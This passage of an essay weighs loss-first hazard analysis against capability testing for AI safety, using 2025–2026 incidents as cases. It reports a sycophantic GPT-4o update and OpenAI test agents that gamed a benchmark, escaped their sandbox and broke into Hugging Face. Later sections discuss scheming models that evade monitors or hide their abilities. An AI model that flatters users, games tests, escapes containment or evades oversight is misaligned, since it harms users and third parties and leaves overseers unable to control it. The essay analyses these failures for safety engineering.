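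An early experiment had suggested that models found all eight rules only when given the fullest instructions. Tetteh and colleagues repeated it under more controlled settings and reported that the effect disappeared. This shows why it is risky for a company to base a safety case on a single automated analysis. A company could run the analysis several times with different models, but models trained on similar data may overlook the same hazards, just as similar analysts do.

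### A pilot inside a company

Mylius recommends that AI companies without a structured method of hazard analysis try STPA on a real system. One or two employees would choose one threat model and learn the method, which Mylius expects to take a few weeks for someone who already works in system safety. They would interview colleagues who know the system well and draw the control structure from those interviews. They would then list the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios and compare them with the hazards the company already knew about.

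The company would assess any new hazards, add safeguards and repeat the analysis to see whether the safeguards work. It would also record staff time and weigh it against the number and severity of the new loss scenarios. If the results were useful, it could extend the pilot to other threat models, reusing much of the control structure.

A pilot like this would address the biggest weakness of the studies of AI companies, their lack of operational data. Employees could find out who can pause a model, how long a pause takes and how many exceptions to the access rules are still in force. They could also rank the hazards, which Carlucci and colleagues deliberately did not do because they had no records of past incidents or reviewers' workloads, and any ranking would have looked more precise than it was.

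The pilot would be less informative about whether losses were a good starting point because, like Google's, it would have no comparison group. Mylius's plan compares the results with what the company already knew, but not with what other employees could have found in the same time by starting from the model's capabilities.

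## What the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

Real incidents have no comparison group either, but they show which dangers companies had listed before anyone got hurt. Three cases are useful for checking this: harm to people who confided in ChatGPT, a break-in by OpenAI's models during a test, and the decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back models that were very good at hacking.

These cases are hard to judge fairly because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. An STPA analysis written after an accident will include that accident. Crediting an approach only for dangers that somebody had noticed or written down beforehand partly corrects for this. Even that is generous, since people write down many dangers that never materialise. Carlucci and colleagues generated about 250 loss scenarios for a single coding agent. If a company could address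 only 25 of them and had no idea which mattered, each would have about a 10% chance of being addressed.

### An update that agreed too much

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

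In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

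OpenAI's check for severe risks covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it wasn't designed to detect sycophancy. None of the ordinary tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured it either. The automated results were good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

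OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion that same month, but continuing to track it would probably not have helped. A persuasion test measures whether a model can change people's minds, whereas a sycophantic model makes them more convinced of what they already think. Sycophancy is also a tendency rather than an ability, since any chatbot can agree with someone and the danger depends on when it does.

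An analyst who started from losses would have written down something like "a user dies or suffers serious harm". A hazard leading to it is that the chatbot encourages someone in a crisis to act on a dangerous belief. STPA's four questions then produce some fairly obvious entries:

- The chatbot does not suggest getting help when a user describes a plan to harm themselves.
- It agrees with a user who is describing a delusion.
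- It suggests getting help only after hours of conversation.
- It drops the subject as soon as the user objects.

The control structure would have revealed more. Users' ratings help to train the model, but OpenAI can't learn from a rating what happens to a user after the conversation ends. A delusional user may well give a thumbs-up to the answer that harms them most. Like the vendor in the invented city, OpenAI was watching a measure that could improve while the danger grew.

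This judgement relies only partly on hindsight, because OpenAI didn't need STPA to identify the hazard. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy and a rule that let testers' unease block a release. A loss-first analysis might have led to both, since it turns each unsafe action into a requirement that somebody has to meet. However, OpenAI says that people sought deeply personal advice from ChatGPT much less a year earlier, so an analyst in 2024 might have ranked the hazard low.

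OpenAI has since agreed to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when its only evidence is rough measurements or testers' impressions. This standard of evidence is much looser than the one for its tracked capabilities, which must be measurable.

### Allegations of deaths and delusions

In November 2025, OpenAI faced seven lawsuits in California, filed on behalf of six adults and a teenager. The suits claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions, even when they had no previous mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), one of the two groups behind the suits, alleges that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o without proper testing. That allegation concerns the model's original release in 2024, so the suits cover much more than an update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

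Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026 (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. On October 14, eight more states also sued, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). They also allege that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing.

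OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In its response to Florida, it listed a tool that predicts users' ages, a more protective setting for minors, and parental controls (*Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI*, Sky News, 2026). In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards, and the Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the eight states' suits may predate it. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of those safeguards did not work as intended.

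It is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a death, and harder still to measure such deaths in total. Suppose ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users died by suicide at a rate of nine per 100,000 a year, roughly the world average. Then

500,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 45,000

of them would die in this way each year even if the chatbot had no effect at all. If it raised the rate by 5%, there would be 2,250 more deaths, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Nobody has shown that such a rise happened, but a trial of the usual kind could not rule it out. Among 100,000 users over one week, the expected number of deaths would be 9 / 52 ≈ 0.17 without the chatbot's influence and about 0.18 with it, a difference far too small for a trial to detect.

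An analyst who starts from deaths still needs to measure a proxy, such as how often the model endorses a delusion in a test conversation.

OpenAI deliberately left harms like these off its list of tracked capabilities because they affect one person at a time. That choice is defensible as long as its ordinary safety work deals with them. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, but not whether they agreed with users too readily. After December 2025, it could less easily say that the problem was clear only in hindsight, because that month 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and 12 other companies about sycophantic and delusional answers (PYMNTS, *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots*, 2025).

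### A break-in during a test

Hacking, by contrast, was on OpenAI's list when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype it never meant to release, could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents in a sandbox, with the safeguards that protect customers switched off so that the test would show their full ability.

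Many agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They got out of the sandbox, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into parts of its systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes clear that nobody had told them to target the company. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test.

The test itself encouraged this. No model has ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. The agents had improvised a message board on a shared internal service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore

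(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives enough dates to show how slowly the company recognised the danger.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about activity on the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
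| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service | They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 8 to 13 | Agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face | They did not detect the break-in |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
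| July 19 and 20 | Another alert led staff back to the hacking test | They stopped the test and found that their own agents were responsible |

OpenAI's framework had covered more than what a model could do. Its cybersecurity threat model included a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox. But the framework required most safeguards only at later stages, unless a model was Critical. This creates a circular problem, because a developer has to choose the containment for a test before learning from it how dangerous the model is.

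OpenAI took too few precautions. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical. Yet OpenAI's technical report describes the July agents successfully attacking hardened production systems, which sounds a lot like part of the definition of Critical. OpenAI could reply that many agents did this together, over many attempts, but an attacker could run many agents too.

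An analyst who started from losses would have treated the test as part of the system and examined "stop the test" as one of its commands. Three of STPA's four questions then match what went wrong. Staff did not stop the test on June 27, they stopped it too late on July 19, and the interruption that began on July 5 was too short.

This match is weak evidence, because it's easy to sort mistakes into categories after reading about them. Better evidence comes from Mylius, who in 2025 had already described a safety team that notices an agent misbehaving and delays shutting it down. Mylius imagined that commercial pressure would cause the delay, whereas OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board. All six of Mylius's losses also fell on the AI company, so the list would not have included harm to Hugging Face. But a company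 that had worked through that scenario would have had to decide who could stop a test, and on what evidence.

OpenAI writes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Hindsight is a better excuse for the response to the June 27 alert than for the response after July 5. Most security alerts come to nothing. If one in 200 alerts like that of June 27 led to a breach, a company that stopped for all of them would stop 199 times for no benefit. By July 5, however, staff had found that agents had taken over an internal service. The staff repaired the weaknesses they knew about and restarted within two days, and the agents found another way out. An analyst working from the constraint that agents must never reach outside systems would have wanted a second, independent barrier before the restart.

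### What OpenAI changed after the breach

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On June 27 the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, but under the new rule staff would be expected to pause it unless they could show that it was safe to continue.

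The company is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate and who can pause or end the work. The lack of such rules is a gap in control, like those Carlucci and colleagues found in companies' published policies. In November OpenAI described a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An agent that acts every ten seconds would take three or four actions in that time, and 360 in the hour that an alert and its review could take. A fast switch would have made no difference on June 27, because the staff decided not to use one.

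OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded that monitoring after studying the breach, so the estimate is weaker evidence than it sounds. OpenAI also claims that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the incident. This claim is more informative because those safeguards existed before the breach. It also makes the decision to test without them or equally strong containment look worse.

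Some of OpenAI's later proposals address more than the model's abilities. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) can continue. Ideally these documents would amount to safety cases, though OpenAI regards that as a distant goal. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, also from September, came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. Such reports could reveal near misses like those of May and June, which fall outside California's reporting rules.

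### Two models held back for their hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The restriction therefore gave defenders a head start of about two months.

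This case shows the value of testing for abilities more clearly than the value of listing them. Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from its scaling policy in February, so no formal threshold required the restriction, and the company acted on what it had learned about the model.

OpenAI's handling of Astra followed its list much more closely. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, and it found and exploited unknown flaws in both.

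The warning changed several things before the public had access:

- OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.
- It monitored all use of Astra with tools, where previously it had monitored only some training and testing.
- It trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks.
- It limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

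OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. It restarted a large training run on August 28, four days before it announced the Critical rating, after putting its new requirements in place. OpenAI itself judged its safeguards sufficient, so outsiders have to trust much of its assessment.

On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but a persistent attacker can try again. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got past the model would be

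1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. OpenAI has other filters and can ban accounts, so the real chance of a successful attack should be lower. The calculation does show why limiting access was a sensible addition to training.

The safeguards can mistake legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, for an attack and slow or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Defenders who had to wait for access may also have taken longer to repair flaws.

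Only part of the credit belongs to the threshold. The two-week training pause came after the Hugging Face breach, but before OpenAI had raised the possibility that Astra was Critical. OpenAI also used the breach to design a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging but not conclusive. If the test had 100 runs, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of never misbehaving during the test.

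Starting from losses would have been a poor substitute for the capability tests here. An analyst who began with "an attack shuts down a hospital" would soon have identified the danger of attackers finding flaws faster than defenders can repair them. But the analysis would have been much the same in 2024 as in 2026, and only a test could show that Astra had made the danger urgent. The analysis might have helped with the next decision, which was who should get access first, because it would have included harm from unrepaired flaws as well as from attacks.

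In these two cases, hindsight can instead make the warnings look exaggerated, because the companies heeded them and no disaster followed. Nobody can observe the attacks that might have happened without the restrictions, so the absence of a catastrophe is not good evidence that the restrictions worked or that they were unnecessary.

### Missed, left out or poorly controlled

| Case | On a capability list beforehand? | What people knew beforehand | What went wrong |
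|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | No | OpenAI discouraged sycophancy, and some testers were uneasy | Ordinary tests missed it, and OpenAI overruled the testers |
| Alleged suicides and delusions | No, because OpenAI's list covers only harm on a very large scale | Attorneys general warned 13 companies in December 2025 | OpenAI left such harms to its ordinary safety work, which the suits allege was inadequate |
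| Hugging Face breach | Yes, including escape from the sandbox | Staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July | OpenAI foresaw the danger but controlled it poorly |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic had no formal threshold for hacking | Anthropic knew of the leap in hacking ability | Nothing comparable, as Anthropic restricted the model |
| Astra | Yes, with a formal threshold | Tests showed Critical ability | Nothing comparable, as OpenAI delayed and restricted the model |

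The chatbot cases most strongly support starting from losses. A list of losses that included "a user dies" would have covered these harms, which capability lists excluded by design. The Hugging Face breach supports modelling control more than it supports either starting point, because OpenAI had already identified both the ability and the escape. The Mythos Preview and Astra cases support capability tests, from which the companies learned when to act.

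In the Hugging Face breach, agents working on separate tasks cooperated through a channel that nobody had designed for them, which seems to have surprised everybody. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this cooperation. An STPA analyst could easily have missed it too, because a control structure shows the connections that people know about, and the agents would have appeared as separate boxes with no line between them.

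OpenAI's testers thought the updated GPT-4o felt off before its release, and its on-call staff had traced the June alert to the hacking test before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI carried on both times because the evidence fell short of what it then required to stop. A longer list of capabilities would not have changed that, and a list of losses would have done so only if it had also led OpenAI to decide in advance how much evidence was enough and who could act on it.

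## Whether loss-first analysis works for general and strategic AI systems

Engineers developed STPA for systems such as spacecraft, aircraft and chemical plants. They know what such a system is for and what its parts can do, and they don't have to worry that a part will try to evade its controls. Developers of the most capable AI models can't assume any of this, so loss-first analysis could fail on the systems that worry people most, even if it works well on a reactor.

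### No fixed conditions of use

Engineers keep a safety argument manageable by limiting what it covers. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes the usual procedure, drawing on doctoral work among safety researchers at the University of York. The designers first draw the system boundary narrowly enough that they don't have to answer for risks they can't control. They then usually consider only the system's intended use, leaving out deliberate abuse, and only certain surroundings. Those surroundings are its **operational design domain**, the idea Khlaaf borrowed from self-driving cars.

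A driverless shuttle bus might have a domain of mapped city streets, in daylight, without snow. Its analysts can then ignore mountain passes, its testers know which roads to drive, and its operator knows to leave it in the depot when snow falls. If the operator ignores the rule, the test results stop meaning much. Say the bus crashes twice per million miles inside its domain and 50 times outside it. With 1% of its miles outside, the overall rate per million miles is

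0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 50 = 2.48,

which is close to what the testers found. With 20% outside, it is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6,

although nothing about the bus has changed.

A general-purpose model has no fixed operating conditions. Customers use it for whatever they like, so the developer doesn't know how much of that use resembles the tests, and the mix of uses can change without anyone deciding to change it. For instance, people asked ChatGPT for personal advice much more in 2025 than a year earlier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as applying to a system "in a given context", but the developer of a general-purpose model can't specify that context.

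In VTT's guide to STPA, a loss-first method, analysts define the system's boundary and operating conditions before they identify any losses. Capability testers can start with less information about where a model will be used, because a model that can't write a working exploit can't write one in a hospital or a power station either.

One reply is to analyse each use separately, as Khlaaf recommends. A large AI company could do this even for a model with thousands of uses. At the 26 engineer-hours that Google spent on its road-closure program, 1,000 uses would take 26,000 hours, or about three months for a team of 50. But an analysis done before release can't cover uses that customers invent afterwards.

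The losses don't depend on how the model is used. A death is unacceptable in any setting, so an analyst can start from deaths and look for the settings where the model is most likely to contribute to one. These would include emergency calls but probably not recipe suggestions. This makes the work finite, but an analyst who picks the wrong settings will miss hazards, just as a tester who picks the wrong abilities will.

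A developer can also create a domain by enforcing limits on how a system is used. Carlucci and colleagues count it as a hazard if somebody gives an agent a task beyond what the company has validated it for. To prevent this, the company would have to state those limits, notice when a task falls outside them, and then stop the agent or watch it more closely. An employer that chooses the agent's tools and tasks can do this. It is much harder with a public chatbot, because a conversation can turn from homework to suicide in a single sentence, and ending it could also do harm.

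The boundary is also harder to draw. *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) examines what counted as the agent when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It could be the trained model, one running copy with its tools and memory, or the whole group of copies that shared discoveries on the message board. The answer matters to Autio because each possibility suggests something different to fix.

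In practice, an analyst using STPA can avoid Autio's question by drawing the system boundary around whatever the designers can control. OpenAI ran the test, the sandbox and the shared service, so all three belong inside, regardless of which one counts as the agent. That boundary would exclude Hugging Face, where the harm occurred, but the analyst can still list the harm as a loss because losses may fall outside the system.

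### Do capability lists come back at the third step?

Leveson and Thomas describe a planned test in which a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software instead fired a live missile that was in a better position. Apparently nobody knew the software could do this.

An STPA analyst who didn't know the system could fire a different missile would have asked the four questions only about "fire the selected missile". The third step of STPA requires a list of commands, which for an AI model looks a lot like a list of capabilities. A critic could therefore argue that loss-first analysis only delays writing the capability list until the third step.

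Carlucci and colleagues largely avoid this by listing the channels through which their agent can act, instead of its skills. Their coding agent has just two commands, writing code and running instructions on the company's computers. One of the unsafe control actions is running instructions that go beyond the assigned task. That entry covers both deleting the wrong file and breaking into another company, so the analyst can write it without knowing whether the agent is skilled enough to do either. Companies can usually list the access they grant, but they have to discover an agent's skills by testing. The list can still miss unintended channels, such as the use of OpenAI's shared service as a message board.

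The agent's skills become important at the fourth step, when the analyst judges which loss scenarios could happen and how strong the safeguards must be. Carlucci and colleagues want the company to detect when the agent becomes too capable for its safeguards, and then strengthen the safeguards or restrict the agent. Detecting this requires capability tests.

The critic is right that loss-first analysts need evidence about capabilities, but that doesn't make their analysis just a list of capabilities. Noticing that the published frameworks name no one who can pause an agent, for example, didn't require knowing what the agent could do.

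Loss-first analysis also uses evidence to check whether the assumptions behind a safeguard are still true, whereas capability-first analysis uses it to check whether a model has reached a threshold. The chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* in *Engineering a Safer World* warns that safe designs often become unsafe when a later change breaks the assumptions of the original hazard analysis. It advises recording those assumptions where people can find them.

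One assumption in the invented city example is that the model only ranks calls. If the vendor's next version can also talk to callers, the losses and the hazard of an urgent call waiting too long stay the same. But the model gains a command, "tell the caller what to do", and the analyst has four new questions to ask about it. A capability tester might well record the same new skill and see nothing dangerous in it.

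This takes a lot of work. If 100 of an agent's 250 loss scenarios rest on assumptions about its abilities, and the company adopts a new model every two months, somebody has to make 600 checks a year. Recording assumptions also doesn't help with the ones people don't realise they are making. The Navy's analysts could hardly have recorded the assumption that the software wouldn't swap missiles, because the possibility had not occurred to anyone. Loss-first and capability-first analysts are equally likely to miss an ability that nobody suspects, so a company that uses both methods shouldn't count them as two independent checks.

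### A model that responds to its controls

Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI model can be both a thing that people control and a controller that makes its own decisions. A valve, by comparison, either follows the computer's command or sticks. In one of their loss scenarios, an AI system has different goals from the ones its designers intended, and it obeys commands, including the command to stop, only when obeying them does not interfere with its own goals.

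Hazard analysts usually assume that whatever causes the trouble is indifferent to the safeguards. Corrosion doesn't seek out the valve that nobody inspects. Take a monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions on nine tasks out of ten, but only 10% on the tenth. If harmful actions are spread evenly, it catches

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.10 ≈ 0.90,

or 90% of them. An agent that could tell the tasks apart, and misbehaved only on the tenth kind, would face a 10% chance of detection. The company's measurement of 90% would be accurate and would tell it almost nothing about this agent.

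Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM, the method they used to study how safeguards weaken, assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, with no "deliberate optimisation against the controls". None of their four patterns requires a scheming agent, so those findings still hold, but the method can't be relied on to find what a scheming agent would do. Similarly, the security arrangements they pieced together from public documents should resist unsophisticated insiders but aren't designed to stop sophisticated ones, which a highly capable agent working against its own company would resemble.

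More broadly, Long describes two approaches to AI safety. Engineers apply methods that other industries have tested for decades, while scientists try to find out how intelligence works. Long sees the choice between these approaches increasingly dividing people who worry about advanced AI from people who are fairly confident that humanity will muddle through. But Long argues that anyone who applies safety assurance to a highly capable system immediately meets the same hard scientific problems that researchers study in **agent foundations**, the theory of what an agent is and how it reasons and pursues goals, so it is unclear how to use the engineers' methods on such a system, or whether they work at all.

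A model with aims of its own could violate two assumptions that engineers make in hazard analysis. Engineers who analyze only intended use assume that any bad intentions belong to the user, and engineers who draw a boundary around the system assume that it will stay inside.

Loss-first analysis may still be useful for general and strategic AI systems, even though it is unclear whether it works for them. Engineers built steam engines for about a century before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. Many boilers exploded in that time, and engineers could learn from each explosion. The steam engine is therefore a good precedent for AI systems whose accidents people can recover from, but not for any system whose first serious accident might be irreversible.

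Barrett and colleagues leave Long's question unanswered. They call it an open question whether their framework applies to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and add that there can't yet be any evidence that it does. They also don't try to solve alignment or decide whether anyone should train more capable systems.

They do see reason for hope, because STPA already covers people, who can also be deceptive and whose minds nobody can read. Engineers have applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive directs thousands of employees, who together know and can do far more than the executive.

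The comparison is useful, but it flatters the AI case. Barrett and colleagues concede that AI may differ in its speed, in how hard it pushes towards a goal, and in how far it can scale up deception. Another difference is that employees don't all think alike. If a fraud needs ten employees, and each has an independent 20% chance of going along with it, the chance that all ten do is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

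or about one in ten million. Ten copies of one model might all go along with it or all refuse, in which case the chance is still 20%. A chief executive gets a good deal of protection from employees who would object or report a colleague, and an overseer of many copies may not.

A superintelligence may also be impossible to control, in which case an analyst has no effective control structure to draw. Barrett and colleagues reply that drawing one could still help designers realise this and decide not to build the system. That would be valuable, but the diagram alone wouldn't show that control is impossible, because an analyst can always add a line marked "shut down" between the overseers and the AI. The analyst would need evidence about the AI to know whether it would comply.

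### Treating the model as a possible attacker

Defenders of STPA have a better reply to the problem of strategy, drawn from security. STPA analysts already assume worst-case surrounding conditions, so they don't have to show that bad luck or an attack is likely. They don't consider attackers until the fourth step, so the table of unsafe control actions for the city's model would be the same whether a transcription error or deliberate deception caused those actions.

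The worst-case assumption covers the system's surroundings, but a scheming model would normally be part of the system. An analyst could therefore assume the worst about callers, hackers and the weather while taking for granted that the model will cooperate.

The analyst can fix this by moving the model outside the boundary and treating it as part of the environment, like the wind, but that is awkward when the developer trains the model and can change it. It is simpler to keep the model inside and assume at the fourth step that it may not cooperate. Carlucci and colleagues did some of this in their scenarios, which include feedback that is actively misleading, a shutdown that works only if the agent cooperates, and an agent that finds another way to do something after a safeguard blocks it.

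An engineer can act on scenarios like these without a theory of agency. For example, the company can require a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent, and can check the agent's reports against records the agent can't access. Banks similarly require two signatures without knowing which cashier is dishonest. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) considers STPA for agents powered by language models. As the title suggests, the aim is to keep the system safe even if the agent is not.

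Loss-first analysis still requires a rough idea of what the system can do. A bank's two-signature rule, for example, is enough against a dishonest cashier who can't forge the second signature. If the analyst sets no limit on the system's capabilities, every safeguard fails in the analysis, and the only safe design is one in which the system can't affect anything. Security analysts avoid this by assuming a certain kind of attacker with certain skills. For an AI model, those assumptions have to come from capability tests.

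The objection about strategy also doesn't apply to many of the trials' results. Barrett and colleagues cite a distinction from the International AI Safety Report between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people overseeing it, and passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it properly. The late shutdowns and the duties assigned to no one in the trials are problems with people, and would need fixing even if no model ever undermined its overseers.

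### What capability tests miss

Capability tests have the same difficulties. Testers can underestimate a model even when it isn't hiding its abilities. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post about an early version of the framework, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that no team of testers can find everything that internet users will find after release. This applies especially to abilities that become dangerous only in combination.

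Rare behaviour is another problem. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, observes that a fault can be too rare to show up in tests and still common enough to occur in use. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, the chance that 10,000 test tasks reveal nothing is

0.99999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90,

or 90%. At ten million tasks a day, customers would see it about 100 times a day.

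A model that conceals an ability poses a worse problem, because more testing of the same kind may not help. A test result is evidence about a model only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Concealing an ability probably takes some skill, so tests may be least reliable for the most capable models, which developers most need to test. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

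Combining the approaches by setting a tolerated probability of loss doesn't help much either. Carlucci and colleagues considered quantifying the risk of losing control and decided that it wasn't possible yet. Researchers have no agreed way to break the path to such a loss into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of models' tendencies are too immature to supply the figures.

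Writing for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If a rule let companies proceed once auditors accepted such a case, the auditors would therefore be making unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to approve. OpenAI is more hopeful, but it also doubts that safety cases for AI can easily match the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

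If Westover is right, starting from either losses or capabilities can't give a developer grounds to declare a very capable model safe. Hazard analysis can still find specific things that could go wrong, and Westover's article gives an example. Thieves could steal an AI company's research insights and use them harmfully, even if the company never builds a dangerous model. Testing the company's models wouldn't reveal this, because the danger depends on what its staff know and how well the company protects that knowledge. An analyst who treated the whole company as the system and asked what could lead to mass deaths would have a reasonable chance of finding it.

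### Where each objection is strong

| | Narrow product | Agent inside a company | System more capable than its overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed conditions of use | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Analysts must know its abilities | Weak | Moderate, and returns with each new model | Strong |
| It may respond strategically to its controls | Weak | Moderate, and growing | Strong |

A product can be narrow even if the model inside it is general. The city's emergency service uses a general-purpose model, but the city's software accepts only a score from 0 to 100 from it for each call, so the model can affect the service only through those scores. Bad scores could still cause deaths, and STPA is well suited to finding out how. If the city later let the model write to its databases or contact hospitals, the objections would become stronger, even if the model itself stayed the same.

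An agent inside a company has far more ways to act, but the company can still decide what it may use, record what it does and repeat the analysis when a new model arrives. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recommends assuring the safety of AI through the whole system around it, which a company is well placed to do because it runs most of that system. The Hugging Face breach shows how quickly a company's description of that system can become wrong. For such agents, the objections are reasons to include uncooperative behaviour in the loss scenarios and to test abilities often, but not to abandon the analysis.

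When an AI system is more capable than its overseers, analysts may not understand what it can do or be able to tell whether it has behaved well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) tries to address this by proposing to train an AI system through debate, in which AI systems argue and a judge decides which has the better case. The sketch depends on four claims: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it will stay about as honest once in use, and people will use it only where they can tolerate some errors.

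That last claim is about losses, so a loss-first analyst could help to assess it. A scientist who used the system to suggest experiments could probably tolerate one dishonest answer in 10,000, since other people would repeat the important experiments, but a government that used it to decide whether an incoming missile was real could not. The difference matters even more with a strategic system, which could save its dishonest answer for when it would do the most damage. The analyst can identify the decisions in which one wrong answer is enough to cause an unacceptable loss, and recommend keeping the system away from them, without first understanding how it works internally.
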